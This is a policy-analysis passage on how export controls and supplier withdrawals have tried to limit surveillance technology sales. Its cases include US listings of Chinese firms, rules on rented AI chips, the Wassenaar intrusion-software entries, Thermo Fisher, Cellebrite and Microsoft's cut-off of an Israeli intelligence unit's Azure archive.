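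The list also names individual legal entities. SenseTime told investors that the restrictions applied only to the one subsidiary on the list. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that SenseTime had bought restricted components through subsidiaries that were not on the list. BIS tried to prevent such purchases in September 2025 by extending the controls to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. It suspended that rule six weeks later, during a trade truce with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

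A list of names also needs constant revision. In TaiwanPlus' *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*, Representative Gregory Meeks complained in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had listed no Chinese company since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. TaiwanPlus also cites a Reuters report that officials had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, which sources said was to avoid tension with Beijing. Officials who decide whether a buyer is a threat also have to protect trade relations.

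A reseller in China that passes an American server to a listed police bureau breaks American law, but American officials rarely find out. The Commerce Department has only about a dozen export control officers posted around the world, and in China they need the government's cooperation to inspect a customer.

### The 2024 proposals on police forces and face recognition

In July 2024, BIS proposed a broader rule than listing police bureaus one at a time. It would have required a licence for any sale to a "foreign-security end user" in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and in countries that the United States embargoes or classes as sponsors of terrorism. The term covered any body with the authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force", from ministries to town police stations. It also covered private firms that did such work for the state, including data centres,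 forensic laboratories and re-education facilities. Firefighters, ambulance crews and search-and-rescue teams were exempt.

The rule would have applied to everything on the Commerce Control List, which includes lightly controlled items such as ordinary computers as well as sensitive technology. BIS would have decided case by case whether a sale carried an unacceptable risk of enabling abuse. *Commerce Proposes Restrictions on U.S. Persons' Support for Foreign Military* (2024) also describes BIS's plan to restrict what Americans could do for foreign security services, including maintaining and repairing foreign equipment for some of them. This would have covered some of the help that export rules on goods miss.

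BIS also proposed an item-based control on face recognition systems that scan crowds, with an exemption for those that unlock phones, cars or offices. A phone compares one face with the owner's stored face, while a crowd system compares each passing face with a database that may hold millions. However, a crowd search can be done by repeating the phone's comparison many times. A buyer of general matching software for door locks could run it against a list of wanted people, so the exemption would have been safest for locks sold as complete, closed devices.

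The proposal also relied on a list of embargoed countries instead of considering how a particular police force behaved. The list did not include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or Egypt, even though French judges had investigated the sale of an interception system to Egypt.

Burke and colleagues quote a late 2024 filing in which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the rule would slow business considerably and lose companies customers who raised no human rights concern. BIS expected the rule to lead to fewer than 200 licence applications, according to the Federal Register. Both could be right, because companies might have given up sales rather than apply, and spent heavily on checking customers who turned out not to be police.

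BIS never made either proposal final in the form it published, and by October 2025 the rule on foreign police had stalled, according to AP. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the Commerce Department's 2025 regulatory agenda lists as withdrawn a rule on adding and removing items controlled for crime control reasons. This may be the face recognition proposal, though the description also fits an older project. A companion rule on military and intelligence buyers was still on the agenda then. BIS had set aside section 744.24 of its regulations for foreign intelligence agencies in that companion proposal, but in November 2026 it used the number for something else.

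### Rented computing power

Section 744.24 now deals with data centres. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could use the same chips without importing them by renting time over the internet on machines in another country. The Financial Times reported that iFlytek, one of the eight firms listed in 2019, was renting Nvidia chips in this way.

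Members of Congress tried four times between September 2024 and September 2025 to close the gap. Burke and colleagues found that all four attempts failed after more than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and trade associations worked on the proposals. The lobbyists' disclosures document this work but don't show whether it changed any votes. AP's total for two decades of lobbying, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, also includes spending on other issues.

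AP's examples show that the 2019 listings had little effect on rented services. Hikvision and Dahua advertised networked surveillance running on Amazon's cloud to customers outside China. Hikvision also advertised a version for Microsoft's cloud, though Microsoft denied providing services to the company. Chinese procurement documents showed that a state-backed research institute had sought $280,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. The documents don't establish that the institute got access, and OpenAI said that it does not support access from China.

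The gap also covered AI services sold to subsidiaries abroad. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), summarising a Financial Times investigation, reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon has accused all three parent companies of ties to China's military. The sales were lawful because the restrictions applied to particular organisations and places, and Singapore was not a restricted place. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described a related loophole that had let American firms sell chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia.

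BIS issued its rule on remote access in November 2026, effective 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The requirement also covers later changes of use, so a data centre in Malaysia that buys chips for local customers cannot switch them to Chinese customers without a licence. Sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as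 China and Russia must identify their end users.

The rule combines a type of chip, a class of customer and a kind of use, which makes it harder to evade than a list of names. It was written in the interest of national security, to prevent the use of remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026), and not with police surveillance in mind. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, scores about 15,800, so a data centre can provide the power of roughly 760 of them before the threshold applies, enough for a great deal of face recognition. Storing police video or running a database of tagged people may need no advanced chip at all, so the accounts that Landasoft opened in 2018 would probably have been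 lawful under this rule.

The United States was loosening its controls on direct sales at about the same time. A House committee reported that the country had cleared nearly 900,000 AI chips for sale to China in six months, some of them for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, but the Senate has not passed it.

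### The European test for covert surveillance

The European Union revised its dual-use regulation in 2021 and added a rule for surveillance tools that are not on its control list. The rule covers products specially designed to monitor people covertly by extracting, collecting or analysing data from computer and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority has told it that such a product is or may be intended for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks show that the product is intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states can also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

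This rule makes repression part of the legal test, whereas the older dual-use rules asked mainly about weapons and armies. It also requires exporters to investigate their customers. However, it covers only products that meet its definition, and the words "specially designed" and "covertly" exclude a lot. Amnesty International's *Out of Control* (2020) reported that three European companies had sold surveillance technology to Chinese customers. The French company now called Idemia had supplied face recognition to Shanghai's police, Sweden's Axis street cameras, and the Dutch firm Noldus software that reads emotion from faces. Street cameras are not covert, and psychologists also use emotion software in experiments, so both would probably fall outside the definition.

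Under the European Commission's guidelines of October 2024, face recognition does not automatically count as a surveillance product, since people also use it to prove who they are, but a tool for analysing stored video may. The exporter therefore has to judge the product's design, which it usually knows more about than the authority does. A DNA kit falls outside the definition of a surveillance product.

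### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The hardest drafting problem came up in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement added two kinds of surveillance technology to its common lists of arms and dual-use goods. The change came after journalists and researchers had traced European spyware and interception systems to governments in the Middle East and North Africa. The Arrangement had 41 member states at the time, and each member writes the lists into its own law. China is not a member.

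One new entry covered systems that monitor a national internet network. It applied only to equipment that did all of the following: analyse traffic on a large network, extract and index its content, search it for particular people, and map the relationships of a person or group (link analysis). A maker might therefore escape the entry by selling the interception equipment and the mapping program as separate products. The entry does not cover a program like i2, which draws charts from records the police already have.

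The other entry concerned hacking tools. The members defined "intrusion software" as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data, or diverts a program from its normal path to carry out outside instructions. They controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone who took an infected laptop abroad would then have committed an export offence.

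Security researchers were alarmed because the definition also described their work. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in an American phone. To prove the flaw matters, the researcher writes a short program, called an exploit, that gets past the phone's protections and makes it carry out an outside command. Under the definition, the exploit is intrusion software. An email to the manufacturer explaining how to build it might be controlled technology, and the researcher might need a licence to send it. While the researcher waits for the licence, a criminal who has found the same flaw could use it. Companies that test their clients' defences by attacking them with permission faced the same problem.

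The breadth of the wording became clear in May 2015, when BIS proposed a US version that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. HP withdrew its sponsorship of that year's Tokyo contest for finding flaws in phones because Japan's version was difficult to comply with. After receiving more than 260 comments, most of them critical, BIS dropped its draft and went back to the group to renegotiate.

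The members amended the entry in December 2017. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it) and "cyber incident response" (sharing information about an attack with those dealing with it). They also narrowed the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and exempted programs that only deliver updates the owner has authorised. The United States adopted these changes in a rule that took effect in March 2022. The rule allows most security work without a licence, but still restricts exports to many foreign government customers and exports by anyone who knows that the tool will be used without the owner's permission.

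The exemptions work because they describe what people are doing with the knowledge, not how the software functions. Attackers and defenders write the same kind of exploit, so a better technical definition alone could not have fixed the rule. The two readings of a link chart present the same difficulty, but in this field the people on the benign side could explain it to the regulators.

Export controls on spyware have had some visible effect. FinFisher, a German spyware maker, went into insolvency in 2022 while prosecutors were investigating it. In 2023 they charged four former managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey's secret service without a licence. FinFisher's product had been used against supporters of the Turkish opposition in 2017. Prosecutors could bring the case because the software was on an export control list and therefore needed a licence.

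A licence can also lend legitimacy to a sale. Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, a general licence to export to dozens of countries and revoked it only in 2016, after a leak of the company's emails exposed its customers. Israel's defence ministry licensed sales of NSO Group's phone spyware, Pegasus. Researchers later found it on the phones of journalists and activists in several countries. Both products were subject to export controls, and both governments approved the sales knowing what the products were.

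### One sale under six rules

The differences between the rules are easier to see in a single case, the sale of link analysis software to the police in Xinjiang.

| Rule | Would the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| US police-equipment ban, from 1989 | No, because the list covers fingerprint systems but not charting software |
| Wassenaar network-monitoring entry, 2013 | No, unless the software is part of a system that intercepts a large network |
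| US Entity List, October 2019 | Yes for a direct sale to a listed bureau; for a sale to an unlisted reseller, only if the seller knows where the software is going |
| EU regulation, 2021 | Probably not, because fraud investigators use the same product and nobody designed it specially for covert surveillance |
| US proposal on foreign police, 2024 (never in force) | Probably, if the seller knows that police will receive it |
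| US remote-access rule, 2026 | No, because the software needs no advanced chips |

No American or European rule in force before October 2019 would have stopped IBM's reseller from buying i2 and selling it to the Xinjiang police. IBM's statement that it complied with all export controls is therefore believable, but we can learn little about the sale from it. Both rules that would have covered a direct sale name the police as the buyer, and when a reseller is involved, both depend on what the seller knows.

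### What the controls stopped

The bans on truncheons and restraints stopped those sales, but China makes its own truncheons, so the bans probably protected few people. The 2019 listings had more business to restrict. AP found that Nvidia's and Intel's partnerships with the big Chinese camera makers lasted until the sanctions. Burke and colleagues report that sales of American surveillance equipment continued at a slower pace, but give no figure for the decline. References to working with the Chinese police also disappeared from the Commerce Department's annual reports for American industry, which could mean less business or only more discretion.

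A listing also does not stop all trade, because officials can grant licences. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 113 licences worth 61 billion dollars for sales to Huawei and 188 worth nearly 42 billion for sales to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, according to figures released by a House committee. Companies do not ship everything that licences allow. Officials had listed both firms on security grounds, not for repression in Xinjiang, so the figures show how licensing can work but not how officials treated Hikvision.

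Hikvision had prepared for the listing. Its president told a Chinese newspaper in May 2019 that most of its chip suppliers were in China and that it could replace the American ones. It roughly doubled its inventory that year. Its revenue then rose 60 percent, from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster without the listing, but the listing did not cripple it. The AI firms had a harder time. Megvii's application to sell shares in Hong Kong lapsed in early 2020, and Yitu gave up a planned flotation in Shanghai in 2021, though both were losing money and investors had other reasons for doubt. SenseTime sold its shares in Hong Kong in December 2021, weeks after the US Treasury had barred Americans from buying them.

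The market for camera chips is a clearer test of whether other suppliers can replace a restricted one. Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, once supplied a large share of the processors in the world's surveillance cameras. In 2020 the United States barred foreign factories that use American technology from making Huawei's chips, and HiSilicon lost most of this business. Lesser-known designers from mainland China and Taiwan, such as Fullhan and SigmaStar, replaced it within a few years, and camera makers continued production.

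Timing also limited the effect. The United States listed the region's police 30 months after the mass referrals to the camps began. By then the police had their servers and software, so the listing could deny them repairs, updates and replacements but could not prevent the detentions that had led to it.

### Self-supply and the value of delay

Technology companies argue that export restrictions push China to develop its own supply. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives this some support. It compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other American firms. The affected suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some whom the controls did not target, and did not replace them with new customers elsewhere. Together, these suppliers lost about $130 billion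 in market value. The study also points to evidence that Chinese firms responded by innovating more and buying more from non-American suppliers.

*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) uses patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies have separated in each field. In fields that had separated more, Chinese firms produced more patents but had lower productivity and market values. A patent can record an effort to reinvent something that a firm could previously buy, so more patents do not necessarily mean equally good products. The measure covers separation from any cause and does not isolate the effect of export controls.

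It is also unclear how much self-supply the controls caused. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and published a plan for replacing imported technology in 2015, years before the listings. The controls probably changed the behaviour of private companies, which had preferred American chips because they were better and now had a reason to buy Chinese ones. American suppliers also helped China replace imported chips. China bought $20.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from American companies in 2024, according to a congressional report cited by Burke and colleagues. Part of the apparent failure of export controls results from controlling chips more tightly than the machines that make them.

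Supporters of the controls reply that delay helps even if China could eventually have built the system itself. A police force that gets a worse system, or gets it two years later, detains fewer people in the meantime. Xu's estimate comes to roughly 60 extra recorded political detentions a year, which suggests that a two-year delay would have prevented more than a hundred.

Delaying a buyer through export controls also weakens later threats, because a buyer who has learned to do without American products will not be deterred by the prospect of losing them. Whether the delay is worth this loss of influence depends on the product and the moment. Chinese firms could already make good cameras and face recognition software in 2019, so controls on those gained little time and used up influence that the United States might have wanted later. Controls on advanced chips can gain more time because the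 chips are much harder to make, but police need relatively few of them. The best opportunity was probably during the early Golden Shield, when Chinese engineers could not yet do the work themselves, if the Falun Gong plaintiffs are right, but the American government was then helping its companies find customers at Chinese security exhibitions.

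## What happened when suppliers withdrew

A supplier can also stop serving a buyer without being forced to by an export ban. Companies have done this several times after someone exposed misuse. The useful facts in each case are how the supplier found out, what it could switch off, and what the buyer kept and did next.

These cases are natural experiments only in a loose sense, because no one can observe how the same police force would have acted had its supplier stayed. The sample is also skewed, because suppliers mostly withdrew after journalists, employees or human rights groups had embarrassed them. It leaves out companies that quietly turned down a customer or quietly kept one.

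### Polaroid in South Africa, 1970 to 1977

Under apartheid, black South Africans over 16 had to carry a passbook that governed where they could live and work, and the police arrested hundreds of thousands of people a year under the pass laws. Every passbook needed a photograph. Polaroid, the American maker of instant film, sold an identity-card system, the ID-2, that produced portraits in about a minute. Employers elsewhere used the same system for staff badges.

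In October 1970 two black Polaroid employees in Massachusetts, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, found out that South Africa was using the company's products for passbooks. They organised protests and called for a boycott. Polaroid sent a team of employees to South Africa, and in January 1971 it announced that it would stop selling to the government. It kept its local distributor, the independent firm Frank & Hirsch, on condition that the firm improve pay and training for its black staff.

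Polaroid's ban on sales to government departments depended on its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, which would earn more by ignoring it. In November 1977 the Boston Globe published evidence from a former Frank & Hirsch employee, Indrus Naidoo, that the firm had kept supplying them. It had sent film in unmarked boxes and billed some of it through a Johannesburg pharmacy. Polaroid ended the distributorship after a manager it sent to investigate confirmed some of the sales.

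Polaroid had more power over its buyer than most suppliers do. It made nearly all the world's instant film until Kodak entered the market in 1976, and each picture used up a sheet that only Polaroid could replace. It could have cut off all of South Africa in 1971, but from Massachusetts it could not cut off the government alone, because the same orders included film for weddings and film for passbooks. An audit of the distributor's books might have found a pharmacy buying far more film than its customers could use, but Polaroid learned of the sales to the government from a whistleblower.

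Polaroid's withdrawal from South Africa probably changed little for people who carried passbooks, because officials could take the photographs on ordinary film, which was only slower. The pass laws lasted until 1986. The protest against Polaroid had more effect, because it helped start the wider campaign for American companies to leave South Africa.

### Thermo Fisher's DNA kits in Xinjiang and Tibet

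A forensic laboratory needs a machine that reads DNA and a steady supply of chemical kits. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities in Xinjiang were collecting DNA from residents aged 12 to 65, and that the police there had bought machines from Thermo Fisher. After pressure from Human Rights Watch and members of Congress, the company announced in February 2019 that it would stop selling its human identification technology in Xinjiang.

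In June 2021 the New York Times reported that contracts and procurement records showed Chinese firms selling Thermo Fisher equipment to the Xinjiang police after the company halted sales in the region. Thermo Fisher replied that its purchasing process was designed to prevent such sales, and that the firms and users in the documents did not appear in its system. As with IBM's records of i2, both accounts can be true if a distributor in another province resold the equipment.

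Thermo Fisher took nearly five more years to extend the halt to Tibet. In September 2022 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, estimated that police there had collected between about 920,000 and 1.2 million DNA samples since 2016, or a quarter to a third of the population. The company stopped selling its human identification products in Tibet at the end of 2023.

Both halts came after most of the known DNA collection. A forensic DNA profile is a list of a few dozen numbers, and once it is in a database the police can search it for decades without buying another kit. Cutting off the kits therefore protects only people whom the police have not yet sampled, such as children and newcomers.

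The halts also applied to only two regions, so they did not cover sales to police elsewhere in China. In 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described a programme to collect DNA from 35 to 70 million men across China and named Thermo Fisher as one of the kit suppliers. Kang found online posts showing that the company promoted its products to Chinese police at conferences and trade shows in 2025. Chinese firms such as AGCU ScienTech make competing kits, so a complete withdrawal would probably make police DNA testing somewhat less convenient and accurate but would not stop it.

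### Cellebrite's phone-unlocking tools

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells equipment that gets past the lock on a phone and copies its contents. Detectives in many countries use it on the phones of murder victims and drug dealers. In October 2020 Cellebrite, citing a change in American regulations, announced that it would stop selling to mainland China and Hong Kong, where campaigners had complained that police were using the equipment on protesters' phones. The Intercept reported in August 2021 that Chinese police had kept buying it. In 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Russian investigators were still using it after Cellebrite had stopped sales to Russia.

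In Serbia, Cellebrite went further than refusing new sales. In December 2024 Amnesty International published a forensic examination of a phone belonging to Slaviša Milanov, a journalist whom police had stopped in his car that February. Amnesty's technicians found traces of Cellebrite's tool and of spyware that someone had installed while the police had the phone. In February 2025 Cellebrite said it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products. Cellebrite learned of the misuse from examinations of the victims' phones. Police use the equipment in their own stations, where the company cannot monitor each phone they connect to it.

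Phone-unlocking tools go out of date much faster than link analysis software because they exploit flaws in the phone's software, which phone makers keep fixing. A police force that stops receiving updates can still open old phones but can open fewer and fewer new ones.

Phone makers can speed this up. Amnesty's researchers also worked out how the tool had opened a Serbian student protester's phone on 25 December 2024, and they shared their findings with Google. Developers have since fixed the flaws, so the same method fails on any Android phone that has the updates. The fix affects police forces everywhere, including buyers whom Cellebrite could not reach, but it protects murderers' phones as well as protesters', so it does not separate repression from legitimate police work.

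### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented withdrawal involved a hosted service, over which a supplier should have the most control. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, commander of the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft engineers then built the unit a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud service. This account comes from +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, based on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and leaked Microsoft documents.

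The unit had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. With Azure it could store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and staff summed up the goal as "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the archive often provided the basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said the army used the archive to find an excuse when it wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason. Other sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by picking up people who were planning attacks. The army says it acts within international law to counter terrorism.

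#### How Microsoft found out

Microsoft (2025) had already announced in May 2025 that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains why the review missed the calls, which were on Microsoft's own machines, mostly in the Netherlands.

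The Guardian and its partners published on 6 August. On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the new allegations. EFF, an American digital rights group, and five other organisations objected that the same firm had carried out the earlier review.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open any of the customer's files. Smith thanked the Guardian, some of whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promises.

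Microsoft could see how much storage a customer used but had promised not to look at the contents. Hospitals and banks would not store records with a company that read its customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But the storage bills for the Netherlands existed in May as well as in August. The difference in August was probably that journalists had told the reviewers which unit, which country and what kind of data to look for.

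Some Microsoft staff may have known more than the bills showed. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of space for audio files. The source said, "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft said it had not been aware of any surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes.

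Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that headquarters sent a team to Israel in the spring of 2026 to find out whether local managers had been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Alon Haimovich, the head of the Israeli office, left in May, as did several managers responsible for governance. Microsoft declined to comment on the report. If Globes is right, a wholly owned subsidiary caused much the same problem as IBM's reseller, because the people who dealt with the customer also depended on the sale.

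Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, reported that the company closed its inquiry on 4 June 2026, with its factual findings unchanged since September. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, reviews of existing work when political conditions change, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. Microsoft will also review how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This may matter more than the other measures, because engineers with such clearances can be barred from telling headquarters what a customer is doing. As The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out, nobody at Microsoft or Covington examined the files' contents, and the summary does not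 mention the departures in Israel.

#### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept the rest of its business with the ministry and continued its work protecting Israel from cyberattacks. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* confirms that the block did not cover the whole army or ministry.

Microsoft separated uses more finely than the other suppliers here. It could stop one activity by one unit without cutting off others, while Polaroid and Thermo Fisher could only stop selling to a place or a type of buyer. But separating uses this way depended on what Microsoft knew about the other accounts. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, alleges that Azure also hosts key parts of Al Minasseq, a system it calls central to Israel's control of Palestinians' movement, according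 to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, asks whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme should also worry about the Word, Excel and Windows licences of the people who run it. Microsoft seems willing to sell the unit office software but not to host the calls. That position is defensible if the aim is to stop supplying what the unit could not easily get elsewhere, since word processors are easy to get, but it is less convincing if the aim is to have no part in the programme.

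#### Where the calls went

The unit had moved its archive before Microsoft cut off the unit's access. According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a republished Guardian report, the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes and left the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the army answered the Guardian's questions about this.

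The ICCL has asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's part in the move. Its evidence includes screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers that purport to show the company raising its limits on how much data a customer can send at once (The Irish Times, *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland*, 2025). The ICCL says the transfer started on 7 August, the day after the article, and that Microsoft did not open its inquiry until 15 August, when the transfer was complete.

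If that timing is right, the quotas could have mattered a great deal, because moving 8,000 terabytes in eight days takes a steady 93 gigabits per second, several hundred times what a fast home connection provides. Microsoft replied that customers own their data and that the transfer was this customer's choice and did not impede the investigation. It did not say in that reply whether it had raised the quotas. In December 2025 the regulator said it was assessing the complaint.

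Microsoft also told The Irish Times that the customer had ended up storing the data with another provider, but named neither. This is the firmest public statement about where the calls went. It is consistent with the reported plan to use Amazon but does not prove that the calls went there. Amazon says it does not discuss customers without their consent and cannot see what they run on its service. In August, the army's spokesperson had told +972 Magazine that Microsoft "is not and has not been" working with the army on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found in its own records.

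Microsoft could have frozen the archive in August, when it first read the allegation, and disabled the accounts after its inquiry. That would have kept the evidence in Europe, where a regulator or court could have asked for it. But Microsoft would have been seizing a government's intelligence files on the basis of a newspaper article, and few governments would then have trusted any foreign cloud provider. A court order would be a better basis for a freeze than a company's own judgement. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned that European laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel.

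#### What Israel did next

Israeli officials described the cut-off as harmless. Fabian, in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, quotes military officials who said the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing. Berger cites others who told the Israeli press that the army's operational capabilities were undamaged. But *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an op-ed published by the Israel Democracy Institute think tank, claims that the loss of services had already affected signals intelligence.

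An army has reason to hide a gap in its intelligence, and the op-ed's case for building clouds under Israeli control is stronger the more the cut-off hurt. Neither side offers evidence that outsiders could check. The officials' claim about the data is the easier one to believe, because Microsoft's account also has the data leaving in August. Losing Azure's AI services may have slowed the analysis of the calls for a while, because rebuilding a customised system elsewhere takes work. Nobody has published evidence that the unit now records fewer people.

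It could move elsewhere because Israel had prepared for a supplier's refusal. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion Israeli government cloud contract called Nimbus. According to leaked Finance Ministry documents that The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* describes, the contract forbids the companies to restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their own terms, and a company that did so would face legal action and heavy penalties. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they accepted this condition. Google said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract, and the op-ed also assumes that they bind Israel, but the leaked documents suggest otherwise.

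Microsoft's decision therefore pushed a customer towards suppliers that had reportedly signed away the right to make the same decision. By May 2026, according to estimates reported by Globes, defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with desktop software. The ministry was due to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. Microsoft was also losing desktop business elsewhere in the government. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* reports that Finance Ministry departments decided to replace Office with Google's equivalent.

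A joint refusal by all three companies in 2021 would probably have delayed the project by the time it takes to order, install and staff a data centre, and left the unit with less computing power for searching and transcribing the calls. The unit could have bought its own machines. A source familiar with the project told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Microsoft cost significantly more than buying servers and processors would have. In raw capacity, 8,000 terabytes fits on 400 disks of 20 terabytes each, or 1,200 disks if the unit keeps three copies. Other sources said the army's own servers could not hold the material, but the army could have bought more.

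Berger warns that security agencies may respond to such cut-offs by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones. Outsiders would then lose a source of information as well as a means of control. The public learned about the archive partly because Microsoft employees and documents were involved, and a state data centre has no foreign employees who could leak information about it.

### What stays behind

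When a supplier withdraws, the buyer keeps what it already has. Polaroid's buyer kept its cameras and the contacts who could get it more film, and Microsoft's kept the data. A buyer of ordinary computer systems keeps most of the working installation.

Kang traced the systems that police use against the Yangs, the family of petitioners in Jiangsu. According to maintenance contracts dated 2025, the systems still run on servers, switches and disks from IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco and Seagate, with Intel and Nvidia chips processing the data and Oracle and VMware software running the database. IBM's ban on sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet does not cover Jiangsu, and it would not bind the independent firms that often hold maintenance contracts.

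This kind of maintenance is easy. If a police data centre has 1,000 disks and 1.5 percent fail each year, which is a normal rate, the contractor needs about 15 replacements annually, and any disk of the right type will do. Servers and switches have more specialised parts, but contractors can buy used machines from around the world and strip them for parts. The maker's refusal starts to matter when the police want to expand the system or new software no longer runs on it.

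After a supplier stops sending updates, security flaws in its installed software go unfixed, but police can keep using the software for years on a network with no internet connection. The Cellebrite case suggests that installed software loses value quickly only when the thing it works on keeps changing. Names, addresses and family ties change slowly, so a ten-year-old program for mapping links between people still works.

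What people learn from working with a technology lasts longest after a supplier withdraws. When IBM broke with Landasoft, the firm's staff kept what they had learned from selling i2. In Israel, knowledge moved in both directions, since some of the Microsoft engineers who worked with Unit 8200 were former members of the unit, which one source said made the collaboration "much easier". Engineers who have built a system for storing a population's phone calls on one company's cloud know how to design another such system.

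Suppliers can prepare for withdrawal before they sell. They can design software to stop working unless they renew its licence every few months, which gives them nearly as much control over an installed copy as the operator of a hosted service has. A maker of consumables can number its packages and trace any found in the wrong laboratory to the distributor who bought them. Both measures burden honest buyers. A hospital or a police force in a democracy also has to trust that a foreign company will not switch off its software by mistake or under political pressure. In the Nimbus contract, the buyer had enough money to refuse such terms.

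The table sets out what a supplier can do after the sale in each case. The entries describe a typical contract, without expiring licences.

| Form of supply | What the supplier can see | What it can stop | What it can recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed copy, such as i2 | The order, which may name only a reseller | Updates, technical help and further copies | Nothing |
| Hardware, such as servers and chips | The first buyer, and sometimes the user who asks for a repair | New machines, and its own repairs and parts, though other firms can supply both | Nothing |
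| Consumable, such as film or DNA kits | How much each distributor orders | All new stock for a country, but one buyer only if distributors cooperate | Unsold stock at most, and never the photographs or DNA profiles |
| Hosted service, such as Azure | The account holder, the amount of storage and the services in use; the content only if it is willing to look and the customer has not encrypted it | One account or all of them, at once | The service itself, but not data that the customer has already copied |

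## Tests of whether AI models can be limited to benign use

Microsoft could cut off the archive of Palestinian calls because it was stored in accounts that Microsoft could identify and close. A language model is a program, trained on a vast amount of text, that writes, translates, sorts or summarises on request, and most current models also write computer code. It is harder to police because monitoring systems and much ordinary office work involve these same tasks.

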